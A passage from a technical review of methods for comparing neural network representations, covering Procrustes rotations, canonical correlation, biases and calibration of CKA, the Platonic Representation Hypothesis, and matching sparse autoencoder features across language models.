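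| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Linear map with a shift | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The flexible maps came closer to the target activations on average, but the rotation was better at identifying the right sentence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the flexible maps reduce error by rescaling directions unequally, which distorts the angles used to find the nearest sentence. The flexible maps also raised CKA above its original value (last column of the table), so a similarity score computed after such a map partly reflects the map rather than the models.

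Zhou and colleagues' rotations worked best in the middle layers, the opposite of what Gabriel and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues' models shared one transformer design, and they had far more sentences for fitting, so rotation does not always fail in middle layers. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also cites a study of image networks trained from different starting points, in which rotation aligned the later layers as accurately as a general linear map. The extra flexibility of a general linear map adds little when two models already share the same geometry.

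The rotated activations also kept information that the receiving model could use. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for the name of one country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of another country's name. This made the first country's capital a more probable answer in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for the German model's own activation and about 50 percent for random activations. The test measured only whether the probability rose, not whether the capital became the model's top answer.

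#### When there are few examples

Flexible maps are particularly risky when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) studied why language models judge factual claims less accurately in other languages than in English. They shifted and rotated the activations for each language towards the English ones, using 750 translated claims and models whose activations had at least 3,072 dimensions. This closed 75 percent of the accuracy gap on average. With an unconstrained map fitted on the same claims, the models' judgements were worse than with unchanged activations.

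With so few claims, a linear map can fit the noise in every training pair. The claims don't fully determine a rotation either, but a rotation cannot delete the directions they leave undetermined, and those directions contained at most 1.7 percent of a new claim's activation.

#### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis is a flexible method that looks for directions in two systems whose values rise and fall together, even if those directions are weak. Its generalized form handles many systems at once. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, compared it with rotation. If Xᵢ holds model i's activations, with one column per input, their version minimises the sum of

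‖ΦᵢᵀXᵢ − ΦⱼᵀXⱼ‖²

over all pairs of models, subject to Φ₁ᵀΦ₁ + Φ₂ᵀΦ₂ + … = I. The constraint applies only to the maps taken together, so they can magnify directions on which the models agree and shrink the others.

The researchers tested the methods on translated sentences from TED talks, using a separate model for each language.

| Correct translation found | Three languages | Ten languages | Worst pair of ten |
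|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 57.1% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| Common space, rotations only | 57.2% | 43.3% | 23.6% |
| Generalized canonical correlation | 62.8% | 48.7% | 28.8% |
| Common space with a correction | 63.7% | 50.3% | 31.4% |

Canonical correlation found more translations than rotation did. The common space was hardly more accurate than separate rotations, so its main benefit here was consistency between maps. This small gain in accuracy makes it less likely that combining five models explains the final-layer advantage in the study by Gabriel and colleagues. However, extra models can help a pair that aligns poorly. Achara and colleagues trained two image networks mostly on outlines of objects and found that the pair aligned better as ordinary networks were added to the common space.

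The correction in the last row is a small neural network that moves every model's rotated activations towards the average of all the models. It improves searches but would be a poor choice for finding differences between models. In a test with ten models, the researchers grouped users' requests by the position of their activations and compared the groups with the requests' true purposes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the score was 0.198 both before and after rotation, because rotation cannot change the distances between activations. The score rose to 0.300 after the correction, so the corrected activations grouped requests by purpose better than the original models' activations did.

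Moving the models towards their average can also cause errors when that average is unreliable. In one test, the space held only two image networks, and outlines replaced half the images used for fitting. A classifier transferred between the networks was right 71.9 percent of the time with rotation alone, but 64.3 percent of the time with this correction.

### The missing comparison with crosscoders

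No published study appears to have used both a crosscoder and either hyperalignment or the shared response model on the same pair of model versions. Lu and colleagues applied the shared response model to image networks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared language models from different developers, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

The closest comparison is *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which tested a crosscoder, other shared dictionaries, separately trained dictionaries and linear maps with a shift on the same four models of about a billion parameters. The paper included neither hyperalignment nor the shared response model, and its models came from four different families. It therefore remains untested whether the features that a crosscoder lists as exclusive to one version of a model would still lack a counterpart after a rotation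 fitted to the same activations.

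## The claim that models converge: centered kernel alignment

Researchers have to fit a rotation, a shared response model or a linear map before using it to compare two models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) requires no fitting. It compares the two models' similarity matrices directly and gives a score from 0 to 1, which makes it practical to compare thousands of pairs of layers. Scores of this kind are also part of the evidence for the broader claim that neural networks represent the world increasingly alike as they grow.

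### From two similarity matrices to one number

Let X hold one model's activations, with one row per unit and one column per input, after subtracting each row's average. Let Y hold the other model's activations for the same inputs. The two models can have different widths. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the score

CKA = ‖XYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

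This is the linear version, which measures the similarity of two inputs by their dot product. The dot products form the similarity matrices XᵀX and YᵀY. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖XYᵀ‖². CKA is therefore the cosine between the two matrices, each written as one long vector.

In a small example, network A represents feature F with strength 2 or −2 and feature G with strength 1 or −1. The table compares network A with a rotated copy and with a network that lacks G.

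| Input | Network A | A rotated by 53° | A without G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| 4 | (−2, −1) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−2, 0) |
| CKA with network A | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

For the last column, XXᵀ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal, while XYᵀ and YYᵀ both have 16 and 0. All other entries are zero. CKA is therefore 16² / (√(16² + 4²) × 16), or 0.97, which is nearly perfect even though the network has lost one of its two features.

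Rotating X does not change its similarity matrix or the CKA score, so CKA could not confirm the rotations that Sawmya and colleagues had fitted. CKA also does not show which features match, because its numerator adds up the squared products of every unit in one model with every unit in the other, without pairing any of them.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), classifies similarity scores by which changes to the activations leave the score the same. Linear CKA stays the same if we reorder the units, rotate or reflect the activations, multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same vector to each. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

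### Why researchers adopted CKA

Before 2019, researchers often compared networks with scores based on canonical correlation. Basic versions of these scores stay the same under any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score gives the same value for all representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs. With so few inputs, as with the linear maps fitted on 128 texts above, an invertible map can generally turn any set of activations into any other, so a trained network and random noise would get the same score. This matters in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are images in their training data.

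Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the relative sizes of directions contain useful information, because networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components. A score that allows arbitrary stretching is not affected by these sizes. In a test on two networks of the same design but different starting points, CKA reliably matched each layer with its counterpart, which the earlier scores had failed to do.

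### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that networks converge towards a shared representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether they are trained on text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is correct, matching the features of unrelated models should become easier as models improve.

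Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave the images to image networks and the captions to language models, then measured how closely the two kinds of model matched in which items they represented as similar. More capable language models matched the image networks more closely.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of language and image models. It identified two ways larger models can get higher scores without representing anything more similarly.

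#### Width relative to the number of inputs

Suppose two models of width d process n inputs, and every activation value is an independent random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CKA is not zero, even though the models have nothing in common.

Each entry of XYᵀ is a sum of n products of independent numbers, so its expected square is n. There are d² entries, which gives

‖XYᵀ‖² ≈ d²n

The diagonal entries of XXᵀ are much larger, because each is a sum of n squares and comes to about n. These d entries contribute dn² to the total, and the roughly d² others contribute n each:

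‖XXᵀ‖² ≈ dn² + d²n = dn(n + d)

The same holds for YYᵀ, so

CKA ≈ d²n / (dn(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

| Width | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Two unrelated models of width 4,096 would have a centered kernel alignment (CKA) score of about 0.8 on 1,000 inputs. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so each input has little similarity to any of the others. Both similarity matrices therefore have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement.

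The problem remains even when models share part of their signal. Gröger and colleagues proved that the measured CKA of such models approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true value is only 0.25.

However, 0.8 is a worst case because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal directions, the calculation above still works with d replaced by an effective dimension

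D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

D equals d if all the variances are equal, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. In the middle layers where Gabriel and colleagues found at least 98 percent of the variance in two directions, D is about 2 or less. Unrelated activations with that spread would score only about 0.002 on 1,000 inputs. But the problem does occur in trained networks. When Gröger and colleagues compared image networks on the same 1,024 images, the chance level rose with the networks' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

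Procrustes distance has the same weakness if researchers fit and score the rotation on the same inputs. When there are far more dimensions than inputs, the vectors in a set of random activations are nearly perpendicular and about equal in length, so a rotation can move one such set almost exactly onto another.

#### Choosing the best pair of layers

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of an image network, so researchers often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

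If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would lie on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller. Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial models made of unrelated random layers, where the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so the errors from width and depth add up.

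### Calibrating the score

Gröger and colleagues correct both errors with a version of the shuffled-pairing test that includes the search for the best layers:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same order for all its layers. Recompute every pair and keep the highest score again.
3. Repeat the second step at least 200 times.
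4. Sort all the highest scores, including T, from lowest to highest. With 200 shuffles and a 5 percent error rate, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 values.
5. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

For example, a score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a perfect score stays at 1. Choosing the best pair of layers after calibrating each pair separately would still favour deeper models.

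The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they form groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only in ways that preserve the grouping. The test of Pythia's answers needed the same restriction.

#### What remained of the convergence

The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image networks. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 model pairs. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals of the similarity matrices and corrects for the subtraction of averages.

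| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance, so language and image models do have something in common. But the tendency for CKA and Procrustes similarity to rise with capability largely vanished. The debiased CKA result suggests that little of the trend was real, although a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible.

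The last two rows use shared nearest neighbours, as Gonen and colleagues did for words. For unrelated models, the expected share of common neighbours is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, this is about 1 percent, regardless of the models' width. The trend remained under this measure, with more capable language models sharing more nearest neighbours with image networks.

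Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. They base the second claim on a form of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs. Its raw values were near 1 and fell to about zero after calibration. This is weak evidence that distances differ. This form of CKA defines closeness so narrowly that almost every item counts as close only to itself, so the test may be unable to detect agreement about distances.

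#### How fine the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024 items, and in such a small collection even the nearest item may not be very similar. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the share of the nearest ten neighbours that the two models had in common fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent when the collection grew to 15 million items.

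In a larger collection, an image network's closest match for a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's closest match may be a caption about the same model of car. Agreement between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew, so its size alone does not explain the drop in agreement between image and language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that the upward trend levels off for newer language models.

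### Two models reading the same caption

Poor agreement can also come from the captions, since each describes only part of a scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, tested this with 16 language models, 3,200 photographs with five captions each and 5,000 video clips with 20 captions each. Averaging a model's activations over all the captions of a scene increased its neighbour agreement with DINOv2 in every case. For Pythia-6.9B, agreement rose from 0.118 to 0.211 on the photographs and from 0.038 to 0.154 on the clips. Some of the disagreement about fine detail is therefore probably due to what captions leave out.

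The same study, from November 2026, found that captions can also make two language models look too similar. Kutlu computed debiased CKA for all 120 pairs of language models, so the models' width does not explain the difference between the rows below.

| Median CKA between two language models | Photographs | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Both read the same caption | 0.574 | 0.525 |
| Each reads a different caption of the same scene | 0.193 | 0.070 |
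| Different captions, corrected for caption noise | 0.865 | 0.763 |

Kutlu treats each activation as the sum of a part that depends on the scene and a part that depends on the particular caption. Two models that read the same caption can agree on both parts, which raises the score, but when they read different captions, the second part acts as noise and lowers it. To correct for the noise, Kutlu estimates how consistently each model represents different captions of the same scene.

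The correction can change which model appears best aligned with images. On the clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher raw CKA with DINOv2 than Pythia-6.9B did (0.268 against 0.171), but a lower corrected CKA (0.516 against 0.546). The encoder's raw score was higher mainly because it was less sensitive to wording. Corrected scores become unreliable when a model's representation of a scene is very inconsistent. Kutlu warns against interpreting the corrected score of 0.919 in one layer of Pythia-160M, where the raw score was 0.004.

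Whether the extra agreement from a shared caption is spurious depends on the question. It is misleading as evidence that two models represent the same scene alike, and it makes comparisons with image networks unfair, because those networks don't receive the caption. But if two versions of a language model respond to wording in the same way, that similarity is real, and an auditor may want to know about it.

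### Scores that do not follow the network's function

Even an accurate CKA value may have little to do with what a network can do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. After each removal, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different starting points.

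CKA detected the change only after they had removed 97 percent of the components, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Procrustes distance detected the change with about 85 percent of the components removed and accuracy at 70 percent. PWCCA, a weighted form of canonical correlation, detected it with about 55 percent removed and accuracy at 75 percent.

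PWCCA had the opposite fault. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different starting points as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer within a single model. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested whether larger differences in each measure correlated with larger differences in performance. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

| What varied between the models | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
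|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting point | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting point and number of components removed | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run only | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |

The third row is closest to an auditor's task. It compares 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned the same way but with different random seeds. They performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on a set of misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. All three measures detected some of this difference using only activations on ordinary sentences, and CKA did worst. The fourth row covers sentences with antonyms, where none of the measures was much use.

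CKA misses small components because it squares the strength of each direction, which lets the largest directions dominate the score. If two representations use the same directions with different strengths, CKA depends on the products of their squared strengths, whereas the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between their strengths. In the example above, losing feature G lowers CKA to 0.97 but lowers the equivalent Procrustes similarity to 0.89.

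This may also explain why Sawmya and colleagues found a high CKA for the smallest Pythia model despite the low correlation between the tables of cosines. The models' widths don't explain it, because with 26,074 questions, two unrelated models of those widths would have a CKA of at most about 0.03.

#### Moving the score without changing the function

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a copy of a set of activations and moved some of them by the same distance in one direction, leaving a share ρ in place. As that distance grows, the CKA between the copy and the original approaches

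ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖² / average squared length) × √D

where m is the average of the activations that stayed in place and D is the effective dimension defined above. Moving a single input has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ can be as small as 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that originally had average length, the limit is 0.001. One input can thus reduce a perfect score to almost nothing.

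The shift need not change the network's output. If it is perpendicular to the next layer's weights, that layer computes the same values as before. A shift can also move a whole category further from the boundary that separates it from another, so the same classifier still works equally well.

Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that could raise or lower CKA at will while hardly changing the networks' behaviour. Outliers can raise the score too, and the paper cites earlier work in which a few dominant data points produced the high CKA between later layers of large networks. A simple check for both problems is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the longest activations.

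### What a corrected score is good for

Researchers can manage most of these problems if they want only a rough comparison. Debiased CKA is close to zero for unrelated activations, and in tests by Gröger and colleagues it closely matched their calibrated score for a single pair of layers. The score still needs calibration when researchers search for the best-matching pair of layers.

The score also becomes more stable with enough inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image networks stabilised at about 10,000 images. A version that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000 because it depends more on which images are chosen. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a way to estimate CKA from small batches, so researchers don't need to hold all the activations in memory at once.

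CKA is most useful for matching layers. It had the highest correlation of the three measures when Ding and colleagues compared different layers, and it works for models with different widths and depths. Researchers can use it to decide which layers to compare before they fit a rotation or train a dictionary.

Centered kernel alignment can also help rank the layers of a model by how much fine-tuning has changed them. The original and fine-tuned versions have the same width and depth, so differences in model size do not distort the ranking. An auditor can start with the layers whose scores stay low after the outliers are removed. A high score does not justify skipping a layer, because fine-tuning could have removed a feature with little variance.

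## Separately trained feature dictionaries: matching features afterwards

CKA can help researchers choose which layers to compare, but it doesn't identify individual features that two models share. The most direct way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and look for pairs of dictionary entries that represent the same thing.

Unlike a rotation, a feature dictionary lists individual features, because training for sparsity favours directions such as "cat" and "car" over mixtures such as "cat + car" and "cat − car". With the mixtures, a text about cats would need two dictionary entries instead of one.

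### Pairing two lists of features

Entry 12 of one dictionary has no relation to entry 12 of another, so researchers must decide how to measure similarity between entries. They can take the cosine between two decoder vectors, but only if both dictionaries use the same coordinates, as they do when both come from one model. Otherwise, they can run the same text through both models, record how strongly each entry activates on every token, and correlate the activations of entries from the two dictionaries. This works for models of any width, but the tokens must line up, so most studies use models that split text into tokens the same way.

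Best-match pairing gives each entry in the first dictionary its most similar entry in the second. One-to-one assignment gives every entry a different partner and maximises the total similarity. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, write the assignment as a search for the matrix P that minimises

‖DP − D′‖²

where D and D′ are the two decoders and P may only reorder the columns of D. This is the Procrustes problem with reorderings in place of rotations, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

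The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Similarity | Second dictionary: French text | Second dictionary: cooking |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary: French text | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First dictionary: French legal text | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Best-match pairing matches both entries on the left to "French text", so the result doesn't show that the second dictionary has no separate entry for legal French. One-to-one assignment pairs "French legal text" with "cooking" because this gives a total of 1.0, higher than the alternative's 0.9, so researchers must discard weak pairs afterwards.

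### The best of many candidates

Searching tens of thousands of candidates raises the best score even if no true match exists. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, but the best of 32,768 random candidates reaches about 0.15. Real decoder vectors are spread unevenly over the dimensions. If they occupied only 50 dimensions, the best random candidate would reach about 0.55.

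Rare features are the main problem when matching features by the correlation of their activity. Suppose a feature responds to a single token in a sample of 22,500, and each of 16,384 candidates in the other dictionary also responds to one token, chosen at random. There is a 52 percent chance that at least one candidate responds to the same token as the feature, which would give the two a correlation of 1.

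Using more text reduces this risk. A shuffled-pairing test can measure the remaining risk if it repeats the whole search after each shuffle, as in the calibration of CKA over many pairs of layers. Comparing the chosen pairs with randomly chosen pairs is not enough, because the random pairs were not selected by a search.

### Two dictionaries for one unchanged model

Even a perfect matching procedure can only match features that both dictionaries contain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much this matters by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each pair used the same layer of the same model and the same data in the same order.

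"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" matches the features of two separately trained dictionaries one-to-one, once by their decoder vectors and once by their encoder vectors. It counts a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared between dictionaries of 32,768 entries for a layer of Pythia-160M, but only 30 percent between dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B.

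The number depends partly on the threshold, but the similarities formed two fairly distinct groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones. Best-match pairing gave almost the same result. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

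Many of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to definite articles and similar words in formal and legal language, and a language model's description of it predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its assigned partner had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to it and responded mostly to punctuation and short connecting words. If the two dictionaries had come from two versions of a model, an auditor could easily have reported a new feature for legal language.

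An unmatched feature alone is therefore not evidence that a model has changed. An auditor also needs to know how many features go unmatched between two dictionaries trained on the same version. Better still, the auditor could train several dictionaries on each version and investigate features that recur across the new version's dictionaries but never appear in the old version's.

The 30 percent figure depends on the size of the dictionaries and how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and fewer active entries per token. SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90 percent agreement between smaller dictionaries trained with the standard penalty.

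A shared random seed, by contrast, can make dictionaries look too consistent. Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE features between successive layers of Gemma 2, and from about the tenth layer onward a language model judged a growing number of the pairs to have the same meaning. But the SAEs' developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive result probably depends on this.

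### Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) included this kind of baseline in *Towards Universality*, which compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, a state-space model. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens through both models and found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any of the 589,824 Mamba features.

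| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs with another random start, same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model with another random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 appeared even when the language model was unchanged. Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the transformer. Mamba had a slight advantage because its extra layers supplied twice as many candidate features.

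The two studies measured different things, which may explain why one found an average of 0.81 and the other found that 42 percent of features were shared. Wang and colleagues allowed several features to share a partner, searched all layers, and used SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty. Two features can also be active on much the same tokens even if their vectors are not nearly parallel.

As a further control, the researchers ran the same search on the models' individual neurons and found almost no correlation. This suggests that searching many candidates doesn't guarantee a high score. But neurons are usually active far more often than SAE features, so they are less likely to match by chance on a few tokens.

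Pairs with a correlation near 1 were the least interesting, since most responded to a single token, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Ranking matches by correlation would therefore put single-token features at the top and could make a real match between abstract features look doubtful.

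The researchers also examined how each model continues a repeated pattern, for example by predicting B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. Both models store B together with the token before it and retrieve it when A appears again. However, Mamba writes this information into its state one token later than might be expected. Two models can therefore have similar features and a similar algorithm but differ in their internal steps.

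### Other pairs of language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features also have similar arrangements in the two models. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart over 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. They discarded features that responded to punctuation or padding, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. About 20 percent of pairs usually remained.

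They compared the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs with two scores. One is SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation that first drops weak directions. The other is the rank correlation between the two dictionaries' tables of distances among features.

| Models compared | SVCCA, matched pairs | SVCCA, random pairs | Distances, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, middle layers | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
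| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |

The matched pairs are clearly not random, but the distances agree only weakly. The high SVCCA scores show that linear maps can align the main directions of the two sets of vectors, which is a much looser requirement than having the same geometry. The scores also cover only the pairs that passed the filters. Even between Gemma 1 and its instruction-tuned version, about half of the pairs were filtered out, and given the seed baseline, it is impossible to tell how many of those reflect a change in the model.

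The researchers' control experiments suggest that the scores depend on the quality of the dictionaries. When they trained two SAEs from different starting points on the same model, Pythia-70m, using only 100 million tokens, the average SVCCA for the same layer was 0.376, about half the score for the two different Gemma 2 models. Usually only 2 to 4 percent of pairs from these poorly trained SAEs passed the filters. When the researchers compared Pythia-70m with a copy that had random weights, 1 percent of pairs passed and the SVCCA scores were very low, so most of the similarity between trained models does come from training.

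### The same features packed differently

Individual matching has another advantage over a rotation when features outnumber dimensions. Take the toy network from the opening section that stores five features in a plane, arranged as a pentagon. A second network could store the same five features in a different order around the pentagon:

| Feature | Angle in network A | Angle in network B |
|---|---|---|
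| 1 | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 72° | 144° |
| 3 | 144° | 288° |
| 4 | 216° | 72° |
| 5 | 288° | 216° |

Features 1 and 2 are 72 degrees apart in network A and 144 degrees apart in network B, so no rotation can align the networks. If each input contains one feature, and all features are equally common and equally strong, the matrix YXᵀ is exactly zero. Then CKA is zero, every rotation fits equally badly, and no linear map can predict one network's activations from the other's. Yet a good five-entry dictionary for each network would recover the same features, and their activities would correlate perfectly.

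Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived how strongly packing affects CKA in general. Suppose two networks store the same n features in m units each, using independent random directions, and the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. Even with unlimited inputs, their CKA is only about

m / (m + n)

For 1,000 features, this gives 0.33 with 500 units and 0.09 with 100 units. The features may still be recoverable from the activations. By the paper's criterion, 100 units are enough to recover them if about ten features are active at a time.

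The ranking of model pairs can even reverse. For two 500-unit networks that each store 1,000 features but share only half of them, the same calculation gives 0.17, so they would seem more alike than two 100-unit networks that share every feature. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. Random packing is close to a worst case, because networks with similar designs and training may pack features in similar ways.

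Packing several features into one unit also affects the pairing of individual units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a unit that represents one feature and a unit in another network that mixes that feature equally with two others. Their correlation is only 1/√3, or 0.58, although both networks represent the feature. In small networks trained to store up to 64 features from different starting points, almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5, judged by how the units weighted their shared features. Replacing the units with SAE features raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8, perhaps because those had learned fewer features in common.

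The evidence from real image networks is more mixed. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers from different starting points. SAE features matched better than the original units in both transformer layers tested and in the deeper ResNet layer, but worse in the intermediate ResNet layer. With linear regression instead, one network's SAE features usually predicted the other network's units better than the original units did. But predicting one network's SAE features from the other's worked less well than predicting units from units. The researchers suspect that the errors of the two imperfect dictionaries added up.

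Two later studies also found that sparse features agree more than raw activations, though not in every case. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that sparse features from image and text models often agreed better than the original activations. They propose that the models encode the same attributes for each item, but along different directions and with different strengths. This would explain why models can agree on an item's nearest neighbours, which share many of its attributes, but agree less on exact distances.

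Liu and colleagues compared the image models DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's sparse code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence that the models already had the same features, because the researchers trained the SAEs jointly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's code, and because the codes gave the regression twice as many inputs as the raw activations did.

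### One dictionary for several models

Joint training can also replace matching. *SharedSAE*, by Ognev and colleagues, gives four language models a shared dictionary of 32,768 features, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. For every stretch of text, training selects 128 features and uses them to reconstruct all four models' activations. The selection is based on all four models half the time and on a single model the other half, so the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

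The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate SAEs did. The activities of its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features that the researchers matched after training separate SAEs.

Part of that agreement comes from the training, which rewards each model's code for reconstructing the other models. In an earlier version of the dictionary, removing this reward lowered the typical correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. The training did not directly reward agreement in meaning, but descriptions written for a feature in one model still usually fitted it in the others. Agreement in function was only moderate, as scores for how a feature relates to a model's input and output had average correlations between models of 0.52 and 0.48.

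A shared list removes the problem of two dictionaries happening to find different features, but it can still produce false differences. Ognev and colleagues first classified features by which models used them on at least 0.1 percent of 20,000 tokens. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22 percent of the features that had seemed specific to one model still did. Another 36 percent turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model. Of the features that all four models had used in the smaller sample, 92 percent were still used by all four.

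The opposite error is also possible. The researchers froze the list and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose base version was one of the original four models. The frozen list reconstructed the new model's activations as well as the model's own SAE did. This helps carry descriptions over to a new model, and six features that the researchers examined closely responded to the same contexts as before. But the procedure cannot add features to the list, so it must describe anything new with old ones. Good reconstruction alone would not show whether an old feature had acquired a second meaning.

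## Gemma 2 before and after chat training: crosscoders

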